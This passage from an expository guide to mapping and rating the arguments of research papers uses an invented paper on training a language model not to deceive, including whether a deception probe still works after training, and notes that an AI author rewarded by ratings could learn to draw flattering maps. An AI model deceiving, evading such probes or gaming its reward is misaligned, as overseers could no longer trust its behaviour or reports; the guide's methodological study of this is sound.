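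Too much charity also distorts the map. U1 is only the claim that the disposition has changed, which is weaker than C's claim that M has removed it. Strengthening U1 to close this gap would attribute to the authors an assumption that their own 20 remaining cases are evidence against, so it is better to leave the gap for raters to see. Charity should not extend to the conclusion either. Weakening C to "M reduces deception on the test prompts" would produce a much better argument, but the map already contains that argument as the one for I.

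### Common errors

The easiest error to make is to miss a bridge premise, because nothing in the text points to it. One paper that Mainen mapped simulates a single nerve cell and finds that slower and faster rhythms of inhibition affect different parts of the cell. The paper then matches the two rhythms to two types of inhibitory cell. The simulation contains neither type, so the match depends on an analogy that the simulation does not demonstrate. Mainen noticed this while tracing what the claim depended on. Someone misrepresenting a study can likewise use an unstated false premise to get from a real result to a conclusion it doesn't support.

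Several results can also depend on the same assumption. In another of the ten papers, the researchers used the same brain scans to choose which regions to examine and to test hypotheses about those regions, which made them more likely to find an effect. Mainen gave this methodological choice its own box and connected the affected results to it. Leaving out such a box makes the results look independent when they could all be wrong for the same reason.

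A second common error is to draw joint support as separate. Suppose P3 and P4 each had their own arrow to C. If someone showed that the probe had never worked, the mapper would cross out P3 but leave P4 supporting C, as though the output of a broken probe were still evidence. Some formats for argument graphs almost force this mistake. In the graphs that *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws from scientific papers, each arrow means that one item directly supports another, and there is no way to show that two items support a third only when combined. The opposite error, drawing separate support as joint, would make C lose all its support if the probe failed.

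A mapper can also mistakenly draw arrows in the order of the text instead of the order of the reasoning. Authors often state a conclusion before the evidence, so a mapper who reads down the page may draw an arrow from C to P4. Putting "so" between the two claims usually shows which way the arrow should go. Here the authors' inference is "The probe rarely fires, so M has removed the disposition", so the arrow should go from P4 to C.

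The word "because" is a less reliable guide, since it can introduce a cause instead of a premise. It does so in the sentence "the probe rarely fires because M has removed the disposition to deceive". The authors observed the probe's output and inferred the cause, so the arrow on the map runs from the claim about the probe to the claim about the disposition. Sentences like this are common in abductive arguments.

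### How SCORE traced claims to statistical results

Researchers traced conclusions back to evidence on a large scale in SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social and behavioural science. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) describe how the team looked for five suitable papers from each of 62 journals for every year from 2009 to 2018. A trained coder read each paper and accepted it if it reported a statistical test on human or social data and a statistically significant result supported a claim in the abstract. The team replaced each rejected paper with another from the same journal and year until it had five or none remained.

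This produced one claim from each of 3,000 papers. For 200 of those papers, coders also extracted every other main claim, including those based on non-significant results or no statistical test. *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (Errington and Tyner, 2022) reports that people had extracted 7,066 claims by hand across the whole programme, and the Center for Open Science, which ran this part of the work, says 3,900 claims were evaluated.

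SCORE's rule identifies the two ends of a line of support, which are the statement in the abstract and the number it ultimately rests on. For the invented paper, a coder would start at C and end at the difference between 150 and 20 deceptive answers. A mapper can use this method to check that each empirical line ends in a specific result. But the trace leaves out U1, which lies between the two ends.

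The gap matters when someone tests the traced result. Miske and colleagues reran the original analyses for 145 papers and reproduced the results precisely in 53% of them, weighting claims so that each paper counted once. For the invented paper, a successful rerun would confirm P1 and P2 but leave C as doubtful as before. Miske and colleagues make a similar point about the results they reproduced, which can be precisely reported and still come from a confounded design. The rule also excludes papers whose main claim has no significance test behind it, such as conceptual papers on alignment.

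### How well models find claims, evidence and links

Mapping by hand is slow, so it would help if language models could do it. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested them on two parts of the job, finding claims and finding the evidence for them. Doctoral students marked both in 100 recent papers on AI and machine learning, and six models then tried to find the same passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score for claims, 0.59 out of 1, and GPT-4-Turbo had the best for evidence, 0.47. In each model's best run on evidence, more than half of the passages it returned were ones the students had not marked.

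Those models are now about two years old, and current ones would probably do much better, but the human figures will stay relevant for longer. When a second group re-annotated 30 of the papers, its agreement with the first, on the same measure, was 0.755 for claims, 0.659 for evidence and 0.617 for the links between them. People with research experience therefore differ noticeably over which evidence belongs to which claim, and some of a model's apparent errors may be defensible readings. For the models' links, Javaji and colleagues measured only the distance between the linked passages, so the benchmark does not show how often the links were right.

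*Sci-MMR* tests newer models on harder material. Li and colleagues had a language model draft argument graphs of papers from journals such as Nature and Science, and experts in each field corrected them. The team used these graphs to make 235 questions. Each question requires combining evidence from several figures, with an average of nine panels. Another model checked whether each answer reached the right conclusion. It also measured how much of the graph's evidence the answer stated, and how many of the intermediate claims linking evidence to conclusion. The table gives the percentages for three of the eight models, and the average for all eight, when they worked directly from the figures.

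| Model | Right conclusion | Evidence stated | Intermediate claims stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7 | 58.5 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 59.3 | 51.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.5 | 61.5 | 51.7 |
| Average of all eight | 46.1 | 51.1 | 40.6 |

GPT-5.5 reached the right conclusion most often but stated fewer than half of the intermediate claims. MiniMax-M3 stated the most evidence but ranked fifth on conclusions. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model could draw the map behind it. These scores probably understate how well the models could map an argument, because the questions did not ask for a map and a model can leave out steps it worked through. Much of the difficulty also came from reading the figures. When the models also received the experts' written evidence, average accuracy rose to 73.5%, though it was still only 54.8% on the hardest third of the questions.

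*FINDLINK* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the arrows in an argument map, because it asks what several findings support when taken together. In its example, a compound lowers the level of a protein in cells, the protein is linked to more severe disease, and blocking the protein helps mice under a particular condition. Each finding may be well sourced without establishing that the compound would treat the disease. The dataset has 10,282 questions about cancers of the digestive system, with the evidence supplied.

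FindLink trains a small model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to list the premises with their sources and study conditions. In the second, it learns to write a plan of how the premises support a claim, including which premises work jointly and which conditions remain unresolved. On questions about connections between findings, its F1 scores out of 100 were 88 for identifying premises, 89 for the relations between them and 78 for judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Without the second stage, the model identified premises slightly better but did much worse on relations and sufficiency.

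FindLink scored 87.3 overall, compared with 68.0 for the same model trained only on final answers and 26 to 29 for four commercial models with no special training. Part of the gap with the commercial models comes from format, because FindLink had trained on thousands of answers structured like the test answers. The difference was much smaller when an AI judge rated the general quality of the answers from 0 to 5, with FindLink getting 4.28 and GPT-5.4-mini getting 3.60.

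Models can also draw graphs of whole papers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to graph 257 AI papers, sorting the claims into main, secondary and tertiary. They planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims and found that automated reviewers caught fewer of the distant ones. This suggests that the graphs track importance to some extent, but authors also tend to repeat their main claims, which would make contradictions of those claims easier to spot. They required every box in the graph to quote its source passage. This protects well against invented claims, but it also excludes bridge premises, which by definition have no passage to quote.

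None of these tests scores a complete map of a paper, with joint support marked and bridge premises written in. The results give some reason to trust a model to collect candidate premises, but less reason to trust its arrows unchecked.

### Who should draw the map

The author knows best which assumptions the argument relies on, but also has a motive to draw a map that makes the paper look stronger than it is. The problem is worse when the author is an AI system and the ratings serve as its reward, because training could favour attractive maps over good arguments.

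A rater has no such motive, and mapping a paper is a good way to understand it. But if each rater draws a separate map, they will rate different steps, and nobody can compare their ratings. The annotators' agreement of 0.617 on links suggests this would happen often.

A model can draft the map cheaply, as commercial reviewing tools such as q.e.d Science's claim tree already do. The most practical method is probably to have a model draft the map and an expert correct it, which is how Li and colleagues built their graphs. The main risk is that the expert will rely too much on a tidy draft and may not notice a missing box, which is harder to spot than a wrong one. Before opening the draft, experts could guard against this by writing down the main conclusion and the bridge premises they expect.

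All raters should then work from the same finished map. Li and colleagues describe even their expert-checked graphs as one plausible reconstruction of a paper's argument among others, so raters should also have a separate place to object to the map. If they objected by giving a step a low rating, it would look like a criticism of the paper.

### Judging from a graph instead of prose

A map also changes how people judge an argument. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GRAPHIONALE* with 204 people who solved puzzles with help from a language model. After answering a puzzle, each person read the model's reasoning for an answer and could then change their own. Some people saw the reasoning as a graph of premises, intermediate conclusions and objections, while others saw the same content as organised text. The model argued for a wrong answer in 5 of the 15 puzzles.

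On verbal logic puzzles, the graphs made people more critical. They followed the wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often and replaced it with the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. There was no reliable difference on easy puzzles. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to gain the most, but the graphs also made them more likely to reject correct reasoning.

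In visual puzzles, where people had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes, the graphs had the opposite effect and lowered the rate at which people corrected the model's errors by 23 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the task and the format, since a graph of statements does not help people check what is in a picture. A rater judging a plot or an image should therefore look at the original as well as the box that describes it.

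Research arguments are closer to the verbal puzzles, but the puzzles had definite answers and supplied all the facts needed to reach them, so nobody had to assess a doubtful bridge premise. The graphs were also short. After the model's instructions had been improved over several rounds, two coders checked 180 graphs and found structural faults in only five. A map of a full paper would be larger and would probably contain more errors.

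Participants preferred the format they did worse with. Those who used graphs to solve verbal puzzles found the graphs less satisfying and more demanding than text, and some complained about the number of branches. Those who solved visual puzzles preferred the graphs, even though the graphs had made their decisions worse. Anyone choosing a format for expert raters should therefore measure how many planted errors the raters catch with each one, because asking which they prefer could lead to the wrong choice.

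## How to rate the step from premises to conclusion

Once the map is finished, the rater has to judge how strongly the premises of each step support its conclusion. There are two ways to ask this, and they can lead to different ratings.

### Two questions about one step

One way is to suppose that the premises are true and ask how probable the conclusion would then be. For the probe results in the invented paper (line B on the map), a rater would answer this:

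> Suppose the probe was 95% accurate on the untrained model and fires on 3% of the trained model's answers. Setting aside the paper's other evidence, how likely is it that M removes the disposition to deceive?

A rater who doubts the 3% figure should record that doubt against P4 and rate the step as though the figure were right. Otherwise the same doubt would lower both ratings. Raters are told to set aside other evidence because the test results and the probe results support C separately, and a rater who has both in mind may rate each arrow by their combined strength.

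The other way is to write out the bridge premise and judge whether it is true. For line B, the rater judges U2, that the probe still measures deception after training with M. For line A, from the test results to C, the rater judges U1, that low deception on the test prompts shows a changed disposition. These questions are narrower and often easier to investigate. An expert on probes may know how often further training disrupts them without having an opinion about M.

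The law of total probability connects the two. If *E* stands for the premises of a step, *U* for its bridge premise and *C* for the conclusion, then

$$P(C\mid E)=P(U\mid E)\,P(C\mid E,U)+P(\text{not }U\mid E)\,P(C\mid E,\text{not }U)$$

A rater might give C a 10% chance before seeing any evidence, because removing a disposition completely is hard, and give U2 a 40% chance of being true. If the probe still works, the fact that it detects nothing raises the probability of C to 55%. If the probe no longer works, its result is not evidence for C, and the probability stays at 10%. Given P3 and P4, the probability of C is therefore 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 28%. The table gives the same rater's figures for both lines.

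| Line | Bridge premise | Chance that it is true | C if it is true | C if it is false | C given the stated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | U1 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B | U2 | 40% | 55% | 10% | 28% |

The rater finds U1 more plausible than U2, yet line A gives C less support, because U1 is only the claim that the disposition has changed, while C is the claim that M has removed it. Someone who rated only the bridge premises would rank the two lines in the wrong order. The answer to the first question is therefore the better source for the rating, and the answer to the second gives the main reason for it.

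### A scale and its anchors

Raters may mean different things by "well supported", so a scale needs anchors, which are descriptions of what particular ratings mean. Examples help most if they keep the evidence fixed and change only the conclusion. The examples below all start from P1 and P2, the premises that deception fell from 30% to 4% on 500 test prompts.

| Rating | Meaning | Example of a conclusion |
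|---|---|---|
| 95% | Someone who accepts the premises would need a far-fetched story to reject the conclusion. | M reduces deception on the test prompts. |
| 80% | The rater can name another explanation but would be surprised if it were right. | M reduces deception on new prompts written in the same way. |
| 50% | The conclusion is about as likely to be false as true. | M reduces deception in most kinds of conversation. |
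| 20% | The conclusion is possible, but something else is more likely. | M removes the disposition to deceive. |
| 5% or less | The premises count heavily against the conclusion or contradict it. | The trained model never deceives. |

The percentages attached to these examples are illustrative. Before rating anything, a panel of experts would want to agree on its own percentages, preferably for steps from real papers.

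A high rating does not always mean that the premises support the conclusion. In the earlier argument about John Paul II, everyone already believes the conclusion, so its probability is close to 100% whatever the premises are. To detect this, a rater can also record how probable the conclusion is without the premises. For John Paul II the two figures are the same, so the premises add no support. For line B the probability rises from 10% without the premises to 28% with them, so the probe results give C some support but leave it more likely false than true.

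The same percentages work for bridge premises, where they mean the chance that the premise is true. Raters can also give the strongest conclusion that they would rate at least 80%. In the invented paper, that might be the claim about new prompts written in the same way. This is more useful to an author than a low number because it shows how far to weaken the claim.

### Why a written premise never replaces the step

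Even with U1 and U2 on the map, the arrows need to be rated as well as the boxes. Lewis Carroll gave the classic reason in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895).

In Carroll's dialogue, Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a short argument from Euclid. Its premises are that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Its conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept the conclusion. Achilles asks it to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes this rule down as a third premise. It then accepts all three premises but still not the conclusion, because it has not yet granted that if these three are true, the conclusion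 must be true. Achilles writes that down too. Months later, his notebook is nearly full, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps.

Nobody replied to the dialogue in print during Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to it, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. *Carroll's Paradox*, from Platonic Realms, gives a common reading of it, that axioms are not enough without rules for drawing consequences from them. Writing a rule down as another premise only lengthens the list of premises, and someone must still apply a rule to them.

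In the probe example too, a rater can accept P3, P4 and U2 and still hesitate over C, because the model might deceive in ways that the probe never detected. The mapper could add a premise that the probe detects every kind of deception, but the rater might then point out that the model could behave differently outside the test. Each added premise may strengthen the argument, but somebody still has to judge how far the whole set supports C, and that judgement is the 55% in the calculation above.

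A mapper might try to close the gap by adding the premise "if P3 and P4 are true, M has removed the disposition". Rating this premise is the same task as rating the step, so it gives the rater nothing new to investigate.

U2 does give the rater something to investigate, since a researcher could test it by training a fresh probe on the trained model and comparing the two probes. If two raters disagree about line B, their ratings of U2 show whether they disagree about the probe or about what a working probe would prove. The philosopher John Pollock notes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that people leave out premises they regard as background in ordinary speech. He recommends that anyone trying to understand how a piece of reasoning works state those premises in full.

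### Where an undercutter attaches

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of reason for giving up a conclusion while keeping the premises. In one of his examples, someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist, Herbert, then says that not all swans are white. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false. A reliable friend, Simon, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt the inference from Herbert's statement to the truth of what he said. It casts no doubt on whether Herbert made the statement, and it is no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent person can be right by accident.

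In Pollock's diagrams, the arrow from a rebutting defeater points to the conclusion, and the arrow from an undercutting defeater points to the inference. An argument map can follow the same rule.

| Objection to the invented paper | What it attacks | Where it goes on the map |
|---|---|---|
| The team miscounted the probe's signals. | A premise | The box for P4 |
| Training with M may have altered the patterns that the probe reads. | The inference | The arrow from P3 and P4 to C |
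| The trained model deceived users in a later test with long conversations. | The conclusion | The box for C |

Where an objection attaches affects what else has to change. The later test counts against C no matter how C is argued for. The objection about altered patterns weakens line B but not line A. If a mapper attached that objection to C, it would wrongly look like evidence that the model still deceives.

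If the map includes U2, the objection about altered patterns is a reason to doubt both U2 and the arrow. A rater who lowers both ratings because of it would count the objection twice. The simplest rule is to attach an undercutter to the bridge premise it contradicts, if the map includes that premise, and otherwise to the arrow.

Authors can answer an undercutter. Simon's remark defeats Herbert's testimony and restores the original conclusion about swans. In the invented paper, if a newly trained probe also stayed quiet, that result would restore much of the support that line B had lost. Pollock's account here sorts arguments into defeated and undefeated, but a rater needs degrees. Almost anyone can say that training "may have" altered something, so the rating should fall only as far as the objection is plausible.

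### The missing premise in misused studies

The closest existing data on such gaps concern health misinformation. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects false claims that cite a real scientific study as proof. Its annotators reconstructed 184 arguments, containing 435 gaps between study and claim, from articles by HealthFeedback, an organisation that reviews health claims with the help of scientists.

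Each argument has an accurate premise, *p*<sub>0</sub>, which the study supports, and a false claim, *c*. The accurate premise does not support the claim by itself. One or more fallacious premises, *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q<sub>N</sub>*, have to be added before it does:

$$\{p_0\}\not\Rightarrow c \qquad\text{but}\qquad \{p_0,q_1,\dots,q_N\}\Rightarrow c$$

The arrow from premises to conclusion means strong support, because Glockner and colleagues considered strict entailment unrealistic for empirical evidence. A fallacious premise is a bridge premise that is false or unjustified.

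In one argument, an accurate premise, that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus, is used to support the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Three details of the study behind the premise each reveal a gap between the premise and the claim.

| Detail of the study | Premise needed to reach the claim |
|---|---|
| The experiments used cell cultures. | The results carry over to people, because the human body consists of cells. |
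| The virus was SARS-CoV-1. | SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, will behave in the same way. |
| The drug was chloroquine. | Hydroxychloroquine will have the same effect. |

Without these details, a reader can't see that anything is missing. The same is true of the invented paper, where the doubt about the probe depends on knowing that its accuracy was measured before training. If the mapper had shortened P3 to "the probe is 95% accurate", a rater would have had little reason to question line B. Raters therefore need access to a paper's methods as well as its map.

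Glockner and colleagues sorted the fallacious premises into nine kinds. The examples in the table are new and are about training a model not to deceive.

| Kind | What the premise wrongly assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | An unclear term means the same thing throughout. | The probe detects "deception", so it detects everything users would call deception. |
| Impossible expectations | Anything short of perfect is worthless. | M leaves some deception, so it is no use. |
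| False equivalence | Things that share one trait behave alike. | Two models are the same size, so M will work equally well on both. |
| False dilemma | There are only two possibilities. | A model that passes the test has either lost the disposition or never had it. |
| Biased sample | An unrepresentative sample stands for the whole. | Prompts about sales show how the model treats all its users. |
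| Hasty generalisation | A very small sample is enough. | M worked on one model, so it works on language models. |
| Causal oversimplification | One thing following another shows the cause, or a single cause explains everything. | Deception fell after training, so nothing but the training mattered. |
| Composition or division | What is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse. | Each answer is honest, so a plan built from the answers is honest. |
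| Exclusion | Evidence against the claim can be left out. | The 20 remaining deceptive answers don't matter. |

The list is useful for prompting raters to look for gaps, but asking them to name the kind of gap works poorly. Annotators' agreement on the kind was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Often more than one name fits. For example, a study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus inhibits DNA repair, and people cited it to claim that COVID-19 vaccines do so too. A rater could say that this argument blurs two meanings of "spike protein" or that it assumes two different proteins behave alike. Exclusion is so broad that it could apply to almost any gap. If raters instead write the missing premise as a sentence, they don't have to choose a name, and other raters can say whether they believe the premise.

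People also struggle to find every gap. On the 70 arguments that all three annotators completed, each annotator found on average 72.5% of the gaps in the final version, even though the articles they read included professional fact-checkers' explanations of what was wrong. Raters of a new research paper have no such help, so they would probably miss more. One precaution is to have at least two people look for missing premises before anyone rates the steps.

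GPT-4 was fairly good at writing the missing premise when Glockner and colleagues gave it the relevant detail of the study. With the better of two prompts, an estimated 87% of its premises would bridge the gap, according to a manual check, but it named the right kind of fallacy for only about half. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) later used synthetic examples to raise a small model's F1 score for naming the fallacies by more than 35 points. However, that model was given the fallacious premise, so it only had to do the easiest part of the task.

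### Models that see the study and accept the claim

A follow-up dataset, MissciPlus, replaces the short summaries with passages from the misused studies. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), four language models judged 84 of the false claims, first from memory and then with the relevant passages. GPT-4 accepted 4% of the false claims from memory and 27% with the passages, even though the passages contained the details that expose the gaps. GPT-3.5's acceptance rate rose from 2% to 39%. The models seem to have treated a study on the same topic as support for the claim.

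A question that presupposes a fault has the opposite problem. When Glockner and colleagues asked models which fallacy a claim involved, the models named one for 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also for 78% to 99% of the true ones. Human and AI raters should therefore judge how well a step holds before trying to name a fault in it.

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested newer models on the same 84 claims. The models could call each claim correct or incorrect, or say there was not enough information. A short prompt asked for a verdict, and a more detailed one gave explicit fact-checking instructions. The first three columns of figures in the table give the percentage of verdicts that were "incorrect", averaged over three runs. The last column gives the percentage of claims for which a model's reasoning matched that of HealthFeedback's experts when the model was given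 the full study and the detailed prompt.

| Model | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt | No study | Reasons matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.5 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.7 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.8 | 44.6 | 76.6 | 8.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better with selected passages, at 48.0%. All three models rejected more of the claims without the study than with it. The models may have memorized the fact-checking articles, which are public.

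The low figures for the short prompt are partly due to the question itself. GPT-5 answered "not enough information" 47% of the time with the short prompt and 10% of the time with the detailed one. That can be a reasonable answer when rating a step, since an experiment on cells doesn't show that a drug fails in people. Calling the claim correct is a clearer mistake, which GPT-5 made 16% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 made 39% of the time when given the full study and the detailed prompt.

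A mismatch with the experts' reasons is not always an error either. Ghafoor and colleagues split the models' explanations into separate lines of reasoning and checked whether each one that differed from the experts' was faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. Between 80% and 87% of each model's lines of reasoning either matched the experts' or passed these checks, so the models may have found good objections that the experts did not mention. That figure deserves some caution because the same three models judged relevance and sufficiency, and one author alone made the final check against the studies.

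The test contained no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The results show that instructions can greatly change a verdict on the same evidence, but not how well any of these models can tell a sound step from a bad one.

### Judges that fill the gap themselves

Deductive puzzles allow a stricter test, because each step either follows or doesn't. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking the steps in proofs that language models wrote from a list of facts and rules. In the first, a language model judged the proof directly and could consult a reference solution. In the second, a language model translated each step into formal logic, and Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, tested whether the step's conclusion followed from the premises it cited.

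| Method of checking | Agreement with human experts on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, with extended reasoning | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Translation by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, then Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The model judges sometimes rejected valid steps that compressed several moves into one. They also accepted steps that omitted a needed premise, which matters more for rating papers. In one proof, a model derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them, although that rule was elsewhere in the puzzle. The model judges passed the step, but Prover9 rejected it because the cited premises did not entail the conclusion. Wu and colleagues describe this as gap-filling, in which a judge silently supplies a premise that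 makes a plausible step work.

For research papers, a gap-filling judge would supply U2 without mentioning it and then rate line B as strong. Judges have to fill some gaps, but when they do so silently, nobody sees which premise was added or asks whether it is true. A sensible safeguard is to make a model judge list the stated premises, then any others it needs, and only then give a rating. Wu and colleagues did not test this safeguard, so anyone using it should check it on steps with a known missing premise.

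A theorem prover would help less with line B than it does with puzzles. It can show that P3 and P4 do not entail C, but it would also fail the good step from P1 and P2 to the claim that M reduces deception on the test prompts. A translator could make line B pass by adding a premise such as "if a working probe is quiet, M has removed the disposition". The proof would then be valid, but all the doubt would now be about the new premise, a claim about the world that a prover can't check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles leave out the ambiguity and probabilistic inference of real reasoning.

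Provers remain useful for the mathematical parts of a paper. They can also test whether a mapper has written out every premise a deductive step needs, because a rejection means that a premise is missing or the translation is wrong.

### Conclusions that outrun the evidence

The best experimental evidence on how experts respond to a weak step comes from research on "spin" in medicine. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) defines spin as reporting that, intentionally or not, makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. An abstract can contain spin even if every number in it is correct.

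*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) covers 93 heart trials in which the main result was not statistically significant. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 48% of them. For example, some authors drew attention to a secondary result or a subgroup in which the treatment had done better.

The review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (2017) summarises a randomised trial in which Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin on clinical oncology researchers. Those who read abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, yet were more interested in reading the full paper. Their doubts about the trial evidently did not cancel the effect of the wording.

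The interval runs almost to zero, so the effect could be very small, and reading an abstract is quicker than rating a mapped argument. Still, the wording swayed readers who worked in the field, which is a reason to have raters estimate what the premises support before they see the paper's conclusion, and then compare the two. A rater who has already written "M reduces deception on similar prompts" is more likely to notice that the paper claims more.

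A common overreach in AI research is to state conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and estimated that 52.5% of their abstracts do this (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a study tests GPT-4o mini with a simple prompt, no tools and no web search, and its abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

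That step needs a bridge premise, roughly that other models, used in other ways, would do no better. An audit by Gringras and Salahshoor gives a general reason to doubt this premise. On an index of AI capability, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used models with a score on the index, so its usual size is uncertain. The audit also doesn't show that any particular conclusion is false, since a newer model might fail in the same way.

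The invented paper has the same weakness. C doesn't specify the models in which M removes the disposition to deceive, and the experiment used only one. Before rating either line, the raters should agree on whether C is about that model or about language models in general. If they choose the broader reading, both lines need another bridge premise, that M affects other models as it affected this one, and the ratings for both should fall.

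## How to find the claims that carry the argument

A rater who has rated every box and arrow on a map still has to decide which ratings matter most. Some claims are load-bearing, meaning that the main conclusion would have much less support without them, while others could be false without changing what a reader should conclude. A rater who can identify the load-bearing claims knows where to spend time.

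### The deletion test

The simplest method is to remove one claim and check whether the main conclusion still follows. If the invented paper had only its test results, this method would classify both P2 and B1 correctly. Without P2, the 4% rate after training, we couldn't tell whether deception had fallen, so C would no longer follow, whereas removing B1, a background statement, wouldn't affect the argument.

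Striking one claim at a time fails on the actual paper because the paper has two lines of support. If the rater strikes P2, the probe results still support C, and if the rater strikes P4, the test results still do. C also keeps its support if the rater strikes only P1, P3, or one of the bridge premises, U1 and U2, so all six look as dispensable as B1. Yet striking P2 and P4 together would leave C with no support.

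A rater could instead ask how far C's probability falls, rather than whether C still follows, but this only partly helps. If either line alone made C 95% probable, losing the other would barely lower C's probability, and P2 would again rank close to B1.

### Adams and Levine's degree of essentialness

The fix is to remove sets of claims as well as single ones. The idea comes from Adams and Levine's work on a different problem, how doubts about premises carry over to a conclusion. Their paper, *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), was partly motivated by the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. But the 1,000 claims that a particular ticket will lose together entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

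The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the definitions. A set of premises is essential if the conclusion no longer follows once the whole set is gone. An essential set is minimal if putting back any one of its members would restore the conclusion. The degree of essentialness of a premise *p* is

$$E(p)=\frac{1}{|S_p|}$$

where *S<sub>p</sub>* is the smallest minimal essential set that contains *p*, and |*S<sub>p</sub>*| is the number of premises in it. A premise that belongs to no minimal essential set has a degree of 0.

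The encyclopedia's example has four premises, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and the conclusion that *p* is true and so is at least one of *q* and *r*. The premises might be that the chair, the treasurer, the secretary and a guest all came to a meeting, and the conclusion that the chair and at least one other officer came. Removing the premise about the chair alone breaks the argument, so its degree is 1. If that premise stays, the argument breaks only if the premises about the treasurer and the secretary are both removed, so each of those has a degree of 1/2. The premise about the guest has a degree of 0.

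Requiring the set to be minimal keeps irrelevant premises out. Removing the premises about the treasurer, the secretary and the guest also breaks the argument, but removing the first two is enough.

The measure applies only to valid arguments, so a mapper must add the bridge premises before using it. Without them, C does not follow from P1 to P4, so the only minimal essential set is the empty one and every claim scores 0. Adding U1 but not U2 would also mislead, because the probe results would score 0 and look like background.

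Even the map's versions of U1 and U2 are too weak for this purpose. U1 claims only that the disposition has changed, and U2 only that the probe still reads deception. For the calculation, U1 has to become "if deception fell from 30% to 4% on the test prompts, M has removed the disposition", and U2 has to become the matching statement about the probe results. Nobody should attribute these stronger versions to the paper. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* defends a similar caution. It shows that moving all of an argument's uncertainty into its premises is possible in principle and makes the argument valid, but holds that people do not argue this way.

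With the stronger versions, either line alone entails C, so a rater has to remove one premise from each line to break the argument, such as P2 and P4, or U1 and P3.

| Claims | Smallest minimal essential set | Degree | Degree if the paper drops the probe evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, U1 | The claim and one premise from line B | 1/2 | 1 |
| P3, P4, U2 | The claim and one premise from line A | 1/2 | not in the argument |
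| B1 to B6 | none | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the deletion test worked on the paper with only test results. When a paper has a single line of argument, each premise in that line is an essential set by itself.

You can also use the measure to find assumptions that two lines share. Suppose one person decided which answers counted as deceptive, both for the test results and for measuring the probe's accuracy. Both lines then depend on the premise that this person judged correctly. Removing that premise breaks both of them, so its degree is 1, twice that of any measurement in the paper. This premise would be easy to overlook because the paper never states it.

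A weakness of the measure is that it counts lines of argument without regard to their strength. Adding a third line, however weak, would lower the degree of every premise in the other two from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Multiplying importance by doubt

Essentialness doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true. P2 and U1 have the same degree, but P2 is a count that anyone with the data can check, while U1 is a large assumption. A rater deciding which claims to examine needs to consider both how important each claim is and how doubtful it is.

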